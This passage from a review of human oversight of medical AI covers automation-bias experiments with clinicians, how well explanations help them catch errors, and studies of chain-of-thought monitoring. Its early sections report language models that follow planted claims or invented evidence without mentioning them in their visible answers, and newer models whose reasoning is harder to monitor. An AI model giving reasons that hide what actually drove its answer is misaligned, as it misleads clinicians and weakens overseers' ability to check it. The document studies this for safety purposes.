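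The removal test is harder to interpret. The model had to quote a phrase from the question for each step of its reasoning, and Afolabi and colleagues blacked out one phrase at a time. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer. The researchers take this as likely evidence that many of the stated steps played no part in reaching the answer, but medical cases often contain more clues than a diagnosis requires. One of their questions describes a baby with repeated infections, pale skin, silver hair and unusual white blood cells. A good doctor who honestly cited the silver hair as a reason would still recognise the syndrome without it.

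They also report that removing steps corrected a larger share of wrong answers than it spoiled of right ones, although overall accuracy fell slightly. That comparison rests on very few questions, because each model had originally got only 8 to 14 wrong, so the planted hints are much better evidence.

In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) ran a far larger test with 8,627 questions. They added either invented clinical evidence for a wrong option or an unsupported claim that it was correct. On 1,153 of the questions, they also checked whether the model's text mentioned this added material. Anyone can read the full reasoning of R1-14B and OSS-120B, but OpenAI withholds GPT-5.4's.

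| | R1-14B | OSS-120B | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the wrong option after invented evidence | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| Chose the wrong option after a bare assertion | 73% | 62% | 49% |
| Visible answer did not mention the invented evidence | 10% | 54% | 52% |
| Visible answer did not mention the assertion | 73% | 93% | 87% |

The assertion misled the models more often than the invented evidence did, and their answers mentioned it less often. When the visible answer did not mention the invented evidence, the model had usually ignored it, choosing the wrong option in only 2% to 15% of cases. But when the answer did not mention the assertion, the model had still followed it in 61% to 88% of cases.

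This could easily happen by accident in a hospital. Linzmayer and Elhadad note that doctors copy a mistaken diagnosis from one progress note to the next until it seems established. A language model that works from those notes may repeat the diagnosis and justify it with the patient's symptoms. A doctor who took this for an independent second opinion would be counting the first doctor's opinion twice.

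Reasoning traces were much more informative than visible answers, mentioning the cue in 81% to 98% of cases. Linzmayer and Elhadad also had another language model try to spot misled answers. Given an open model's trace and instructions on what to look for, it caught 78% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of the sound ones. It never caught more than 32% from visible answers. Even with the trace, fewer than half of its alarms would be correct if 5% of answers were misled. Clinicians who use the leading commercial models usually do not get the full trace.

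Earlier tests on general questions found less disclosure, even in reasoning traces. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Such rates depend heavily on the hint and on what counts as a mention, so the higher medical figures do not necessarily mean that models have become more likely to disclose the hints they use.

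A cue can also influence a trace that never mentions it. Linzmayer and Elhadad took 40 such traces from R1-14B, cut them off at various points and attached the beginnings to the same question without the cue. They let the model finish 30 times from each point. When the cue had been invented evidence, about the first third of the trace was enough to give the wrong answer a 50% chance. When it had been a bare assertion, it took nearly three quarters. The sample is small, and without a comparison set of normal traces it is unclear how far the later shift reflects the way this model usually settles on an answer.

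### Predicting the next answer from the stated reasons

Stated reasons can be informative without being complete. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, measured how far they help an observer to predict what the model will do next. The observer, which is another language model, sees one case with the answer and then predicts the answer to a similar case, with and without the reasoning from the first. If $a_{\text{no}}$ is its accuracy without the reasoning and $a_{\text{cot}}$ its accuracy with it, the gain is

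$$\frac{a_{\text{cot}} - a_{\text{no}}}{1 - a_{\text{no}}}$$

An observer whose accuracy rises from 70% to 80% has made a third of the possible improvement. On this measure, three fairly small models scored between 30% and 38% on seven tasks, which included predicting diabetes, heart disease and the return of breast cancer from patient records. The highest possible score was between 64% and 73%, because the models sometimes answered the same question differently and no explanation could have helped an observer predict that. The models' reasoning was therefore useful, which the results with planted cues alone would not suggest.

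One of these models, Olmo3-7B, named glucose as the deciding factor for diabetes. Its answers fit this explanation, with yes for every patient with glucose in the diabetic range and no for 99% of the others. The gain was 77%. Lewis-Lim and colleagues then trained the model to write shorter reasoning, and its answers became erratic. It said yes for about half of the patients in the borderline range and a quarter of those with normal glucose. The reasoning still presented borderline glucose as the main risk factor, and the gain fell to 12%. A doctor reading a single case would have seen much the same sensible explanation before and after this training.

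The reasoning was least helpful when the second patient differed from the first in a way that changed the model's answer, which is when a doctor would most need it. In those cases, observers who had read the reasoning did 2 to 3 percentage points worse than those who had not.

### Looking inside the network

If neither heatmaps nor written reasons are reliable, the remaining option is to work out what the network is doing. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to break language models down into understandable parts and describe how they interact. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. The team now concentrates on safety work that could bring benefits within 18 months. A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering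 by Google DeepMind's team.

Part of Anthropic's reason is that written reasoning may become less useful for checking a model. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The team has had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, though it does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. These translations are post hoc explanations, so their faithfulness needs testing too.

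In a more optimistic essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers misread early evidence as showing that networks tangle unrelated ideas together. In an image network with ordinary design improvements, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. Cammarata offers this as a working hypothesis. If it holds for medical networks, developers could find shortcuts the networks had learned without relying on heatmaps. But a radiologist would still need to know how thousands of neurons combined to produce one patient's result, and whether that result was right.

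## Experiments on whether clinicians notice wrong AI advice

To test whether clinicians notice wrong AI advice, researchers usually ask them to judge cases while seeing AI output, some of which is wrong. The researchers know the right answers, and they either alter some of the output or choose cases on which a real program fails. They can then measure how many errors the clinicians correct and how many correct outputs the clinicians overturn.

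### What counts as being misled

A radiologist who agrees with a wrong AI suggestion may have been swayed by it or may have made the same mistake without it. Researchers can tell which only if the radiologist also judged the same case unaided. They use the term "negative consultation" for cases where a clinician was right alone but wrong after seeing the AI's output. Some studies use a looser rule. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with residents reading breast images, counted any answer that matched the wrong suggestion as automation bias, even if the resident would have given that answer anyway.

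Automation bias takes two forms. A clinician who gives up a correct judgement for a wrong cue makes a commission error, and one who misses something the software did not flag makes an omission error. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) uses these standard terms. Most experiments test for commission errors, which are easier to stage.

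### Following a wrong suggestion

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale on which 1 and 2 mean benign and 4 and 5 mean probable cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that the radiologists wrongly believed an AI program had produced. The suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust them, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

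| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that even the very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years of experience, assigned mammograms the wrong category more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

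According to Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers did not test the radiologists without the supposed AI, so the third column does not show their normal performance. If the inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly on their own, good suggestions raised their accuracy by 20 points and bad ones lowered it by 40. If they would have rated only 40% correctly, the good suggestions helped more than the bad ones hurt. The experiment shows that the suggestions had a very large influence, but not how much worse a radiologist does with a wrong suggestion than with none.

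The suggestions for the main set of 40 were right 70% of the time. Weighting the two columns by that proportion gives an overall accuracy of about 62% for the inexperienced radiologists, 64% for the moderately experienced and 71% for the very experienced. The first two groups therefore did worse than the supposed program they were checking, partly because they also departed from about a fifth of its correct suggestions. Some of these mistakes would have been harmless, since a 1 and a 2 both mean that nothing needs doing.

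*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a smaller study, had nine readers assess 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some of the scans, the software had marked a harmless quirk of an artery as an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in the vessel wall. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the software, but in only 7 of 30 with the false alarm on the screen. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. Each group had so few readers that one person who was especially suspicious or trusting of the software could change the pattern.

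### Tumour cells and a ten-second countdown

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) used a working program instead of invented suggestions. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then repeat the task at least two weeks later with the program's estimates on the screen. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, which is roughly the percentage of tumour cells a sample needs for direct DNA sequencing of the tumour.

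The experts made 560 estimates with the program. In 67 of them, they moved their estimate across the 25% line to agree with it, and they were right 29 times and wrong 38 times. The researchers report the wrong changes as a 7% automation bias rate (38 of 560). An earlier review had found rates of 6% to 11% in other specialties.

The 7% is a share of all 560 estimates, including those where the program was right and those where the expert was wrong from the start. Experts must have given way more often than that in the cases where they were initially right and the program was wrong. The 7% therefore cannot be compared with the figures from the mammography experiment to show that pathologists are much harder to mislead than radiologists.

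The program nevertheless brought the estimates closer to the truth. With no time limit, the experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. But the advice also moved slightly more estimates across the 25% threshold in the wrong direction than in the right one, which matters more for a patient whose test depends on that threshold.

Some of the 67 changes may have had nothing to do with the program. Every expert worked unaided first, and nobody repeated the task without AI. A pathologist who says 24% one day could easily say 27% two weeks later, so a comparison group without AI would probably have crossed the threshold sometimes too.

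The experts had a ten-second countdown for half of the images in each round. Automation bias was equally frequent with and without the countdown, occurring in 19 of 280 estimates in each condition. The resulting errors were larger under time pressure, averaging 27.8 points instead of 19.4, but this difference could well be due to chance because each average comes from only 19 cases that varied widely.

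There is better evidence that hurried experts lean more on the program. Psychologists measure this with the weight of advice. If $I$ is a person's initial estimate, $A$ the advice and $F$ the final estimate, the weight is

$$w = \frac{F - I}{A - I}$$

A pathologist who first estimates 20%, sees the program's estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues used a version of this measure that always falls between 0 and 1. The weight rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under the countdown, a statistically significant change.

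Moving halfway towards the program's estimate is sensible, because the average of two independent and about equally good estimates is usually better than either. But if the true figure in this example is 20%, the pathologist's new estimate is on the wrong side of the 25% line and counts as automation bias. Clinicians who adjust their estimates this way will therefore have some negative consultations, which they could avoid completely only by ignoring the program or by knowing when it is wrong.

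### Missing what the software missed

Omission errors are harder to study because the AI gives the reader nothing to disagree with. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes an experiment in which ten readers from the British breast screening service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* adds that they looked at these cases less often and for shorter periods.

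This result is more worrying than the one from the mammography ratings because it includes a comparison with unaided reading and concerns missed cancers. Suppose software finds 90 of 100 cancers, and the radiologist accepts all of its correct marks. A radiologist who searched the images as carefully as before would find about 7 of the remaining 10, but at the lower rate would find only about 4. The radiologist and software together would still find more cancers than the software alone, but the radiologist's contribution would be nearly halved. If the radiologist reads the images before seeing any output, as in the second-reader arrangement, a missing mark cannot have this effect.

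The experiment was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors in the test set. Sánchez treats the result as a signal that needs confirming.

### Faulty advice from a language model

Language models add a difficulty because they can generate equally fluent arguments for wrong and right diagnoses. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on using these models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, along with the usual reference works. Half of the physicians received unmodified recommendations, and the other half received versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

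Assessors scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. The average score was 84.9% for physicians given sound recommendations and 73.3% for those given the faulty set, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Their first-choice diagnoses were 90.5% and 76.1% accurate, respectively.

These averages include the three cases in which both groups saw the same sound advice. If the errors did not lower scores on those cases, the drop on the three faulty cases was about twice the average, or roughly 28 points on the reasoning score. Consulting the model was optional, and only about 70% of the physicians did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The effect on those who read a faulty recommendation was therefore probably larger still.

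As Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot prove that training does not work, though it is sometimes taken as proof. It also had no group without AI, so part of the gap may come from help that the second group did not receive.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer trial by the same researchers, using ChatGPT-5.1. They again put errors into three of six cases, this time for all 72 physicians. Half of the physicians also saw a statement of the model's accuracy on benchmarks, and a traffic light for each case based on ratings by three other language models. This half scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The result is encouraging, but the physicians may have deferred to the traffic light instead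 of checking the recommendations themselves. If so, they would miss an error that all the models made.

Physicians may be no more likely to be misled by wrong advice from an AI than from a person. Sánchez and Roy et al. both describe an experiment in which researchers presented the same wrong advice as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally in both cases. Replacing a colleague's opinion with a program's does not necessarily introduce a new weakness, since both can be wrong, although one program can repeat its error in every hospital that uses it.

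### Rejecting correct advice

Clinicians can also trust software too little. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, calls this algorithmic aversion and lists it alongside automation bias.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) gave professional radiologists different combinations of an AI's predictions and contextual information about the patient. The contextual information improved their performance, but the AI predictions did not on average, because the radiologists gave them too little weight and combined them wrongly with their own impressions.

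The second mistake was to treat the AI's prediction as independent evidence. Suppose the odds of pneumonia are 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. A radiologist notices a faint shadow on the X-ray that triples the odds to 3 to 4, or about 43%. The AI's prediction also implies that the odds should triple, but it is based on the same shadow. A radiologist who triples the odds again counts the shadow twice and arrives at 9 to 4, or about 69%. Giving the prediction too little weight changes the estimate too little, which does the most harm when the AI has detected something the radiologist missed.

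Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, each case should go either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with the AI's help. This approach conflicts directly with the idea that a clinician should check every output, and it depends on knowing beforehand which cases the AI handles well.

*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) looks at individual radiologists instead of averages across them. It covers 140 radiologists, 324 patients and 15 questions about chest X-rays. The radiologists estimated the probability of each finding, and their error was the difference between that estimate and the reference answer, on a scale of 0 to 100. Without AI assistance, the average error ranged from about 6 points for the best radiologist to 14 for the worst.

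With AI, some radiologists improved by up to 1.4 points and others got worse by up to 1.3. When judging whether the X-ray was abnormal at all, they ranged from 5.6 points better to 8.9 points worse. Part of that spread is noise, but after a correction for it, the half who benefited most still gained 0.47 points on average and the other half lost 0.36. The overall average was close to zero because these gains and losses largely cancelled out.

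Yu and colleagues could not predict which radiologists would benefit from AI. Years of experience, specialising in chest imaging and having used AI before made no significant difference. Weaker radiologists did not reliably gain more either, although many people had assumed they would. The researchers show that a statistical artefact can create this impression. A radiologist who has bad luck on the unaided cases looks weak, and will tend to do better next time with or without AI. Weaker radiologists appeared to benefit much more when the team measured skill and improvement on the same cases, but the association was no longer significant when they used separate cases.

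Inaccurate AI predictions made the radiologists perform worse across all findings combined, and on half of the findings when each was analyzed separately.

### A model that outscored its users

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomised 50 physicians to work on up to six difficult written cases in an hour, with or without access to GPT-4. Both groups could use conventional reference sources. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without. The adjusted difference of 2 points had a confidence interval from −4 to 8, so a modest benefit remains possible. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, 16 points above the physicians who worked without it.

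Doctors may have rejected good advice in this study, as people often say, but they also had to write their own questions, and some may never have obtained the answers that scored 92%. The researchers suggested that doctors may have prompted the model poorly, held on to a first impression or dismissed correct suggestions, but according to Sánchez they tested none of these explanations. The scores also gave credit for listing evidence for and against each diagnosis, which a language model does consistently but a doctor with about nine minutes per case may not. The confidence interval for the 16-point lead runs from 2 to 30 points.

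GPT-4 is several generations old, but the advantage of the model alone has held up well. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) describes newer research in which models often match physicians and sometimes exceed them. An OpenAI model also did better than physicians in the emergency-department study mentioned earlier.

The finding that physicians did not benefit has had less support from later research. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised simulation from 2026, cites a later trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved decisions about patient care, and other studies that suggest larger gains when physicians have had training or the model is part of a collaborative routine. The simulation also found signs of overreliance. Higher scores and overreliance could plausibly occur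 together, because a physician who accepts more advice from a good model will usually score higher and will also accept more of its errors.

### Who is more easily misled

Experience partly protected clinicians against wrong suggestions in the mammography and aneurysm experiments. In the pathology experiment, reliance on the program fell by 0.06 with each step up a four-step scale of experience. Yet Yu and colleagues found that experience did not predict who benefited from AI. These results are compatible because experienced clinicians who give less weight to a program avoid some of its errors but also miss some of its good advice, and the two effects can cancel out.

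Expertise may even be a disadvantage in some settings. Roy and colleagues cite an analysis of older mammography software, which raised sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points for the least discriminating readers and lowered it by 14.5 points for the six most discriminating. Assigning a senior radiologist to oversight may therefore not solve the problem.

Asking clinicians how sure they are would also not reliably identify the cases in which the software has misled them. Pathologists who had been surer of their unaided estimate relied slightly less on the program afterwards, but the association was only borderline significant. Those who felt surer while using the program relied on it more. Their confidence may have led them to accept its estimate, or agreeing with it may have made them more confident.

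How hard an output is to check also seems to matter. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more when an output is harder to verify, and that junior trainees and non-specialists agree more often with wrong outputs. Sánchez uses this difficulty to explain why AI has helped in detection tasks but not clearly in open-ended diagnosis. A radiologist can check a marked spot by looking at it, whereas checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. No trial has tested that explanation directly.

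### What a test leaves out

Clinicians saw wrong suggestions far more often in these experiments than they normally would. The suggestions were wrong in 30% of the main mammography set and in half of the cases in the language model trials, so the total harm in practice would be smaller. The inexperienced radiologists were 60 percentage points less accurate with a wrong suggestion than with a right one, but if only 1% of suggestions were wrong, this would lower their overall accuracy by 0.6 points.

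However, clinicians might catch a smaller share of real errors because people tend to watch a reliable system less closely. Researchers also tend to include a far higher proportion of patients with disease than a clinic would see. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) used equal numbers of women with and without cancer, partly to study how a high proportion of cancer cases affects readers.

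Records of real patients show that clinicians also miss machine errors in practice. *Black Box Warning* describes a study of heart tracings that a machine had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm. Clinicians accepted the label in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary treatment with drugs to control the rhythm or prevent clots. They corrected the other three quarters, a better rate than the very experienced radiologists achieved when given wrong suggestions.

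Participants in the experiments could not harm a patient or be sued, which may have made them less careful. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that their countdown differs from the pressure of a long list of cases. Their experts had no clinical information about the patients. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 orthopaedic physicians judged the same cases twice in one day and could not look anything up in between. In most of the experiments, participants also could not ask a colleague.

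One of the main reasons for having clinicians check AI advice is that they know about the patient. An experiment that withholds this information will underestimate how well a radiologist notices wrong advice when they have the referral letter, last year's scan and time to read them, though it may be a fair test of a radiologist who has only 60 seconds.

The reference answers can be wrong too. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, asked 51 high-school students to look for arthritis on 50 knee X-rays, with and without an AI program. Scored against the labels in a public database, the students' accuracy rose from 60.4% without the program to 65.3% with it, a significant gain. A panel of one radiologist and two radiology residents then regraded the images and found 23 of them too uncertain to classify. On the remaining 27, accuracy rose from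 78.4% to 80.8%, which was not significant. The students were not clinicians, but the same problem applies to clinicians. If the program has learned the database's mistakes, a person who correctly overrides it is scored as wrong.

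## Experiments on whether explanations and other aids improve the check

An explanation improves human oversight if it leads clinicians to accept more of the software's correct outputs and reject more of its wrong ones. Many experiments instead measure how much clinicians trust the software or how often they agree with it. Both can rise while oversight gets worse, because clinicians who trust the software more also accept more of its errors. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues note in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* that studies often rely on automated metrics instead of testing users. Their own study includes a measure of appropriate reliance.

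Average accuracy is a better measure than trust but, as an earlier example showed, it can rise while more of the software's errors get past the clinician. With $e$ again standing for the software's error rate, $d$ for the share of errors that clinicians correct and $f$ for the share of correct outputs they overturn, an explanation changes accuracy by

$$e\,\Delta d - (1 - e)\,\Delta f$$

If the software is wrong in 5% of cases, lowering $f$ by 1 percentage point raises accuracy by 0.95 points. To achieve the same gain by exposing errors, the explanation would have to raise $d$ by 19 points. Researchers can distinguish these gains only if they report results for correct and wrong outputs separately.

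### Heatmaps on the wrong part of the X-ray

In a randomised experiment published in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether explanations help clinicians notice a faulty model. The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, according to Malcom and Smith in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Participants read about patients with acute respiratory failure, which has several common causes that are hard to tell apart. For each patient, they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a long-term lung disease) were each a cause.

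Each clinician saw nine cases that included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. According to The Hospitalist, the first two came without AI, the next six with AI predictions, and the last with advice from a hypothetical colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see a heatmap with each prediction and 231 to see the prediction alone.

Some of the predictions came from a reasonably accurate model, and others from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. For example, one model gave patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia, and its heatmap highlighted signs of low bone density, which are unrelated to pneumonia.

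Without AI, the clinicians made the right judgement 73% of the time. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives their accuracy with each kind of help:

| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Deliberately biased | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. Most of the loss was in specificity, as clinicians diagnosed more diseases that patients did not have. Adding heatmaps recovered only 2.2 points, a gain that was not statistically significant. Heatmaps also raised accuracy by 1.5 points with the standard model. If they had revealed the bias, they should have helped far more with the biased models.

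The researchers had expected the heatmaps to work. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that they had made the explanations obvious, with the model "completely focused" on areas unrelated to the illness. According to Healthcare Dive, the researchers later suggested three possible reasons the heatmaps did not help: nearly 67% of the participants did not know that a model could be systematically biased, many may have needed more practice with heatmaps, and a written description might have been clearer than a picture. The experiment did not test any of these reasons.

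To use such a heatmap, the clinician also has to notice that the colour is over bone, infer that the prediction depends on bone, and then disregard the prediction. Past experience would give clinicians little reason to do this, because technical tests show that heatmaps often miss the abnormality anyway. Even if the heatmaps had exposed every biased prediction, accuracy would probably have returned only to about 73%, because clinicians would still have had to diagnose those patients without the model's help.

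The participants had a median age of 34 and were not radiologists, who might have understood the heatmaps better. They also answered an online survey, with no patients waiting. In an editorial quoted by AuntMinnie, Rohan Khera and colleagues say that time pressure would probably make the errors worse.

### Catching errors or following good advice

Explanations have done better in other experiments, but most of the gains seem to come from clinicians following correct advice. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) describes a classifier that detects features dermatologists use to tell melanoma from a harmless mole, such as black dots at the edge. It diagnoses melanoma if it detects at least two such features. Its explanation names the features and outlines them on the image, so a dermatologist can look for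 each one.

In their study, 116 clinicians diagnosed images with the classifier's answer, and later with its explanation as well. Most had also diagnosed images unaided. Their balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was 66.2% unaided, 72.3% with the answer and 73.2% with the explanation. The small gain from adding the explanation could easily be due to chance. However, the explanation raised their trust in the classifier by about 18% and their confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12%.

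They also agreed with the classifier slightly more often with the explanations (79.5% of cases) than without them (77.1%). When the classifier was wrong, they agreed with it in 67.9% of cases with the explanations and 63.0% without. That increase was not statistically significant, but there was no sign that the explanations helped anyone catch errors, even though they would have looked successful in a study that measured only trust.

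In a follow-up study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), 76 dermatologists judged 16 images each, half of them melanomas, first with the classifier's answer and then with its explanation too. Balanced accuracy rose significantly, from 79.9% to 82.7%. It improved for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22. The researchers suggest that the result may be better than in the earlier study because the classifier was more accurate, it showed only its highest-confidence explanation, and the dermatologists no longer had to rate their trust and confidence after each image.

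The published figures allow a rough estimate of where this gain came from in one group, 25 dermatologists who used a dedicated eye tracker and made 400 diagnoses in each phase. They agreed with the classifier 342 times without explanations and 355 times with them, an increase of 13. Their accuracy rose by 2.3 percentage points, or about 9 diagnoses. Since melanoma and mole were the only possible answers, these figures imply about 11 more agreements with correct outputs and 2 more with wrong ones. The improvement in this group therefore came entirely from agreeing more often when the classifier was right, but the group was small and its gain was not statistically significant by itself.

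Another experiment compared two kinds of explanation for chest X-rays. In it, 220 American physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight X-rays with advice from a supposed AI program. Radiologists had in fact written the advice and made it wrong for two of the X-rays. Half of the explanations were local and put a box around the part of the X-ray that supported the diagnosis. The others were global and showed a typical X-ray of the same disease for comparison.

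| Explanation | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Box on the X-ray | 92.8% | 23.6% |
| Typical example | 85.3% | 26.1% |

The boxes significantly improved accuracy when the advice was right, but not when it was wrong. Physicians spent less time considering advice with a box and accepted it more readily whether it was right or wrong. They did not rate the boxes as significantly more useful, so they may not have noticed the effect. Every physician saw some kind of explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether either kind is better than none.

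A larger improvement comes from a trial published in *The Lancet Digital Health* and described in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026). Fifty radiologists and 75 less expert readers looked for bleeding on 50 CT scans of the head, working without AI, with its predictions alone, or with predictions and marks on the scan. The AI was right in 80% of cases. *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* appears to be an earlier account of the same trial, with participants from ten countries.

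When the AI was right and marked the scan, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times as high as without AI (95% confidence interval 1.49 to 2.28). For a reader who would be right 80% of the time alone, this would mean an accuracy of about 88%. Because the comparison is with no AI, it includes the benefit of the prediction itself. It also covers only correct advice, so it does not show whether the marks helped anyone notice incorrect predictions.

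The trial's main finding was that readers lost more accuracy by rejecting correct advice than by accepting wrong advice. This is partly because there were four correct outputs for every wrong one. In every 100 cases, a reader who rejected 10% of the correct outputs and accepted 30% of the wrong ones would wrongly reject 8 and wrongly accept 6, despite being much worse at catching errors than at accepting correct advice. Real software is often right more than 80% of the time, so the imbalance would be greater in a hospital. Marks that persuade readers to accept good advice may therefore be very valuable to patients, but they do not correct the software's own errors.

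Some explanations add very little even on average. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time when working alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a saliency map. Only the first increase was statistically significant.

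Another 2026 review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found 13 studies of how explanations affected performance. Explanations improved it in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. The count weights large and small studies equally and mixes very different kinds of explanation, so it mainly shows that explanations cannot be assumed to help. In two studies the review mentions, explanations of incorrect advice lowered clinicians' trust in the AI. Oversight needs this effect, but lower trust does not guarantee that a clinician will reject the advice or find the right answer.

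### When checking is cheaper than solving the case

The results may differ because some explanations save the person checking more work than others. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. In their experiments, people tried to solve mazes with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made the AI's answer easier to check than the maze was to solve. Fok and Weld similarly argue that explanations help people make better decisions with AI only to the extent that the explanations let people verify the AI's answer.

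The idea can be put as a simple inequality. Let $p$ be the chance, in the clinician's view, that the output is wrong, $b$ the benefit of catching an error, and $c$ the cost of a check that would reveal it. Checking is worth the effort if

$$p\,b > c$$

Suppose a radiologist behaves as though catching an error were worth ten minutes of work. That is far too little for a missed cancer, but a radiologist with a long list of scans may act that way. If the radiologist thinks 5% of outputs are wrong, a check is worthwhile only when it takes less than 30 seconds. At 1%, the limit falls to 6 seconds. An explanation can reduce $c$, the time a check takes, but the reduction has to be larger as the software improves. If checking the explanation takes as long as reading the scan from scratch, the explanation gives the radiologist no extra reason to check.

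This account explains fairly well why the heatmaps failed in the respiratory failure experiment. A patch of colour over the bones reflects something about the model, but it does not make it quicker to decide whether the patient has pneumonia. A box around a suspected nodule saves work because the radiologist can look inside it and judge. Naming the features of a melanoma helps in a similar way, since a dermatologist who is told that there are black dots at the edge of a mole can look for them.

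*Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (2026) tested this idea more directly by recording how people looked at chest X-rays while deciding whether there was fluid around the lungs. It found that explanations people could verify encouraged them to check the evidence in the image. The AI's recommendation was right for 18 of the X-rays and wrong for 6. The same 6 X-rays had wrong recommendations for every participant, so the study could not fully separate the effect of a wrong recommendation from the difficulty of those images. The recommendations were also unusually easy to check, since the answer was yes or no and all the evidence was in one image.

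Other diagnoses depend on many findings, and an explanation may make only some of them easy to check. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026) observed radiologists working out how far a cancer had spread. One kind of explanation let them verify individual lesions and notice local errors, but not check how the system had combined the lesions into a stage. A radiologist using it could therefore confirm every lesion and still accept the wrong stage. Another kind resembled clinical reasoning more closely, and the radiologists trusted it most, but it took more mental effort.

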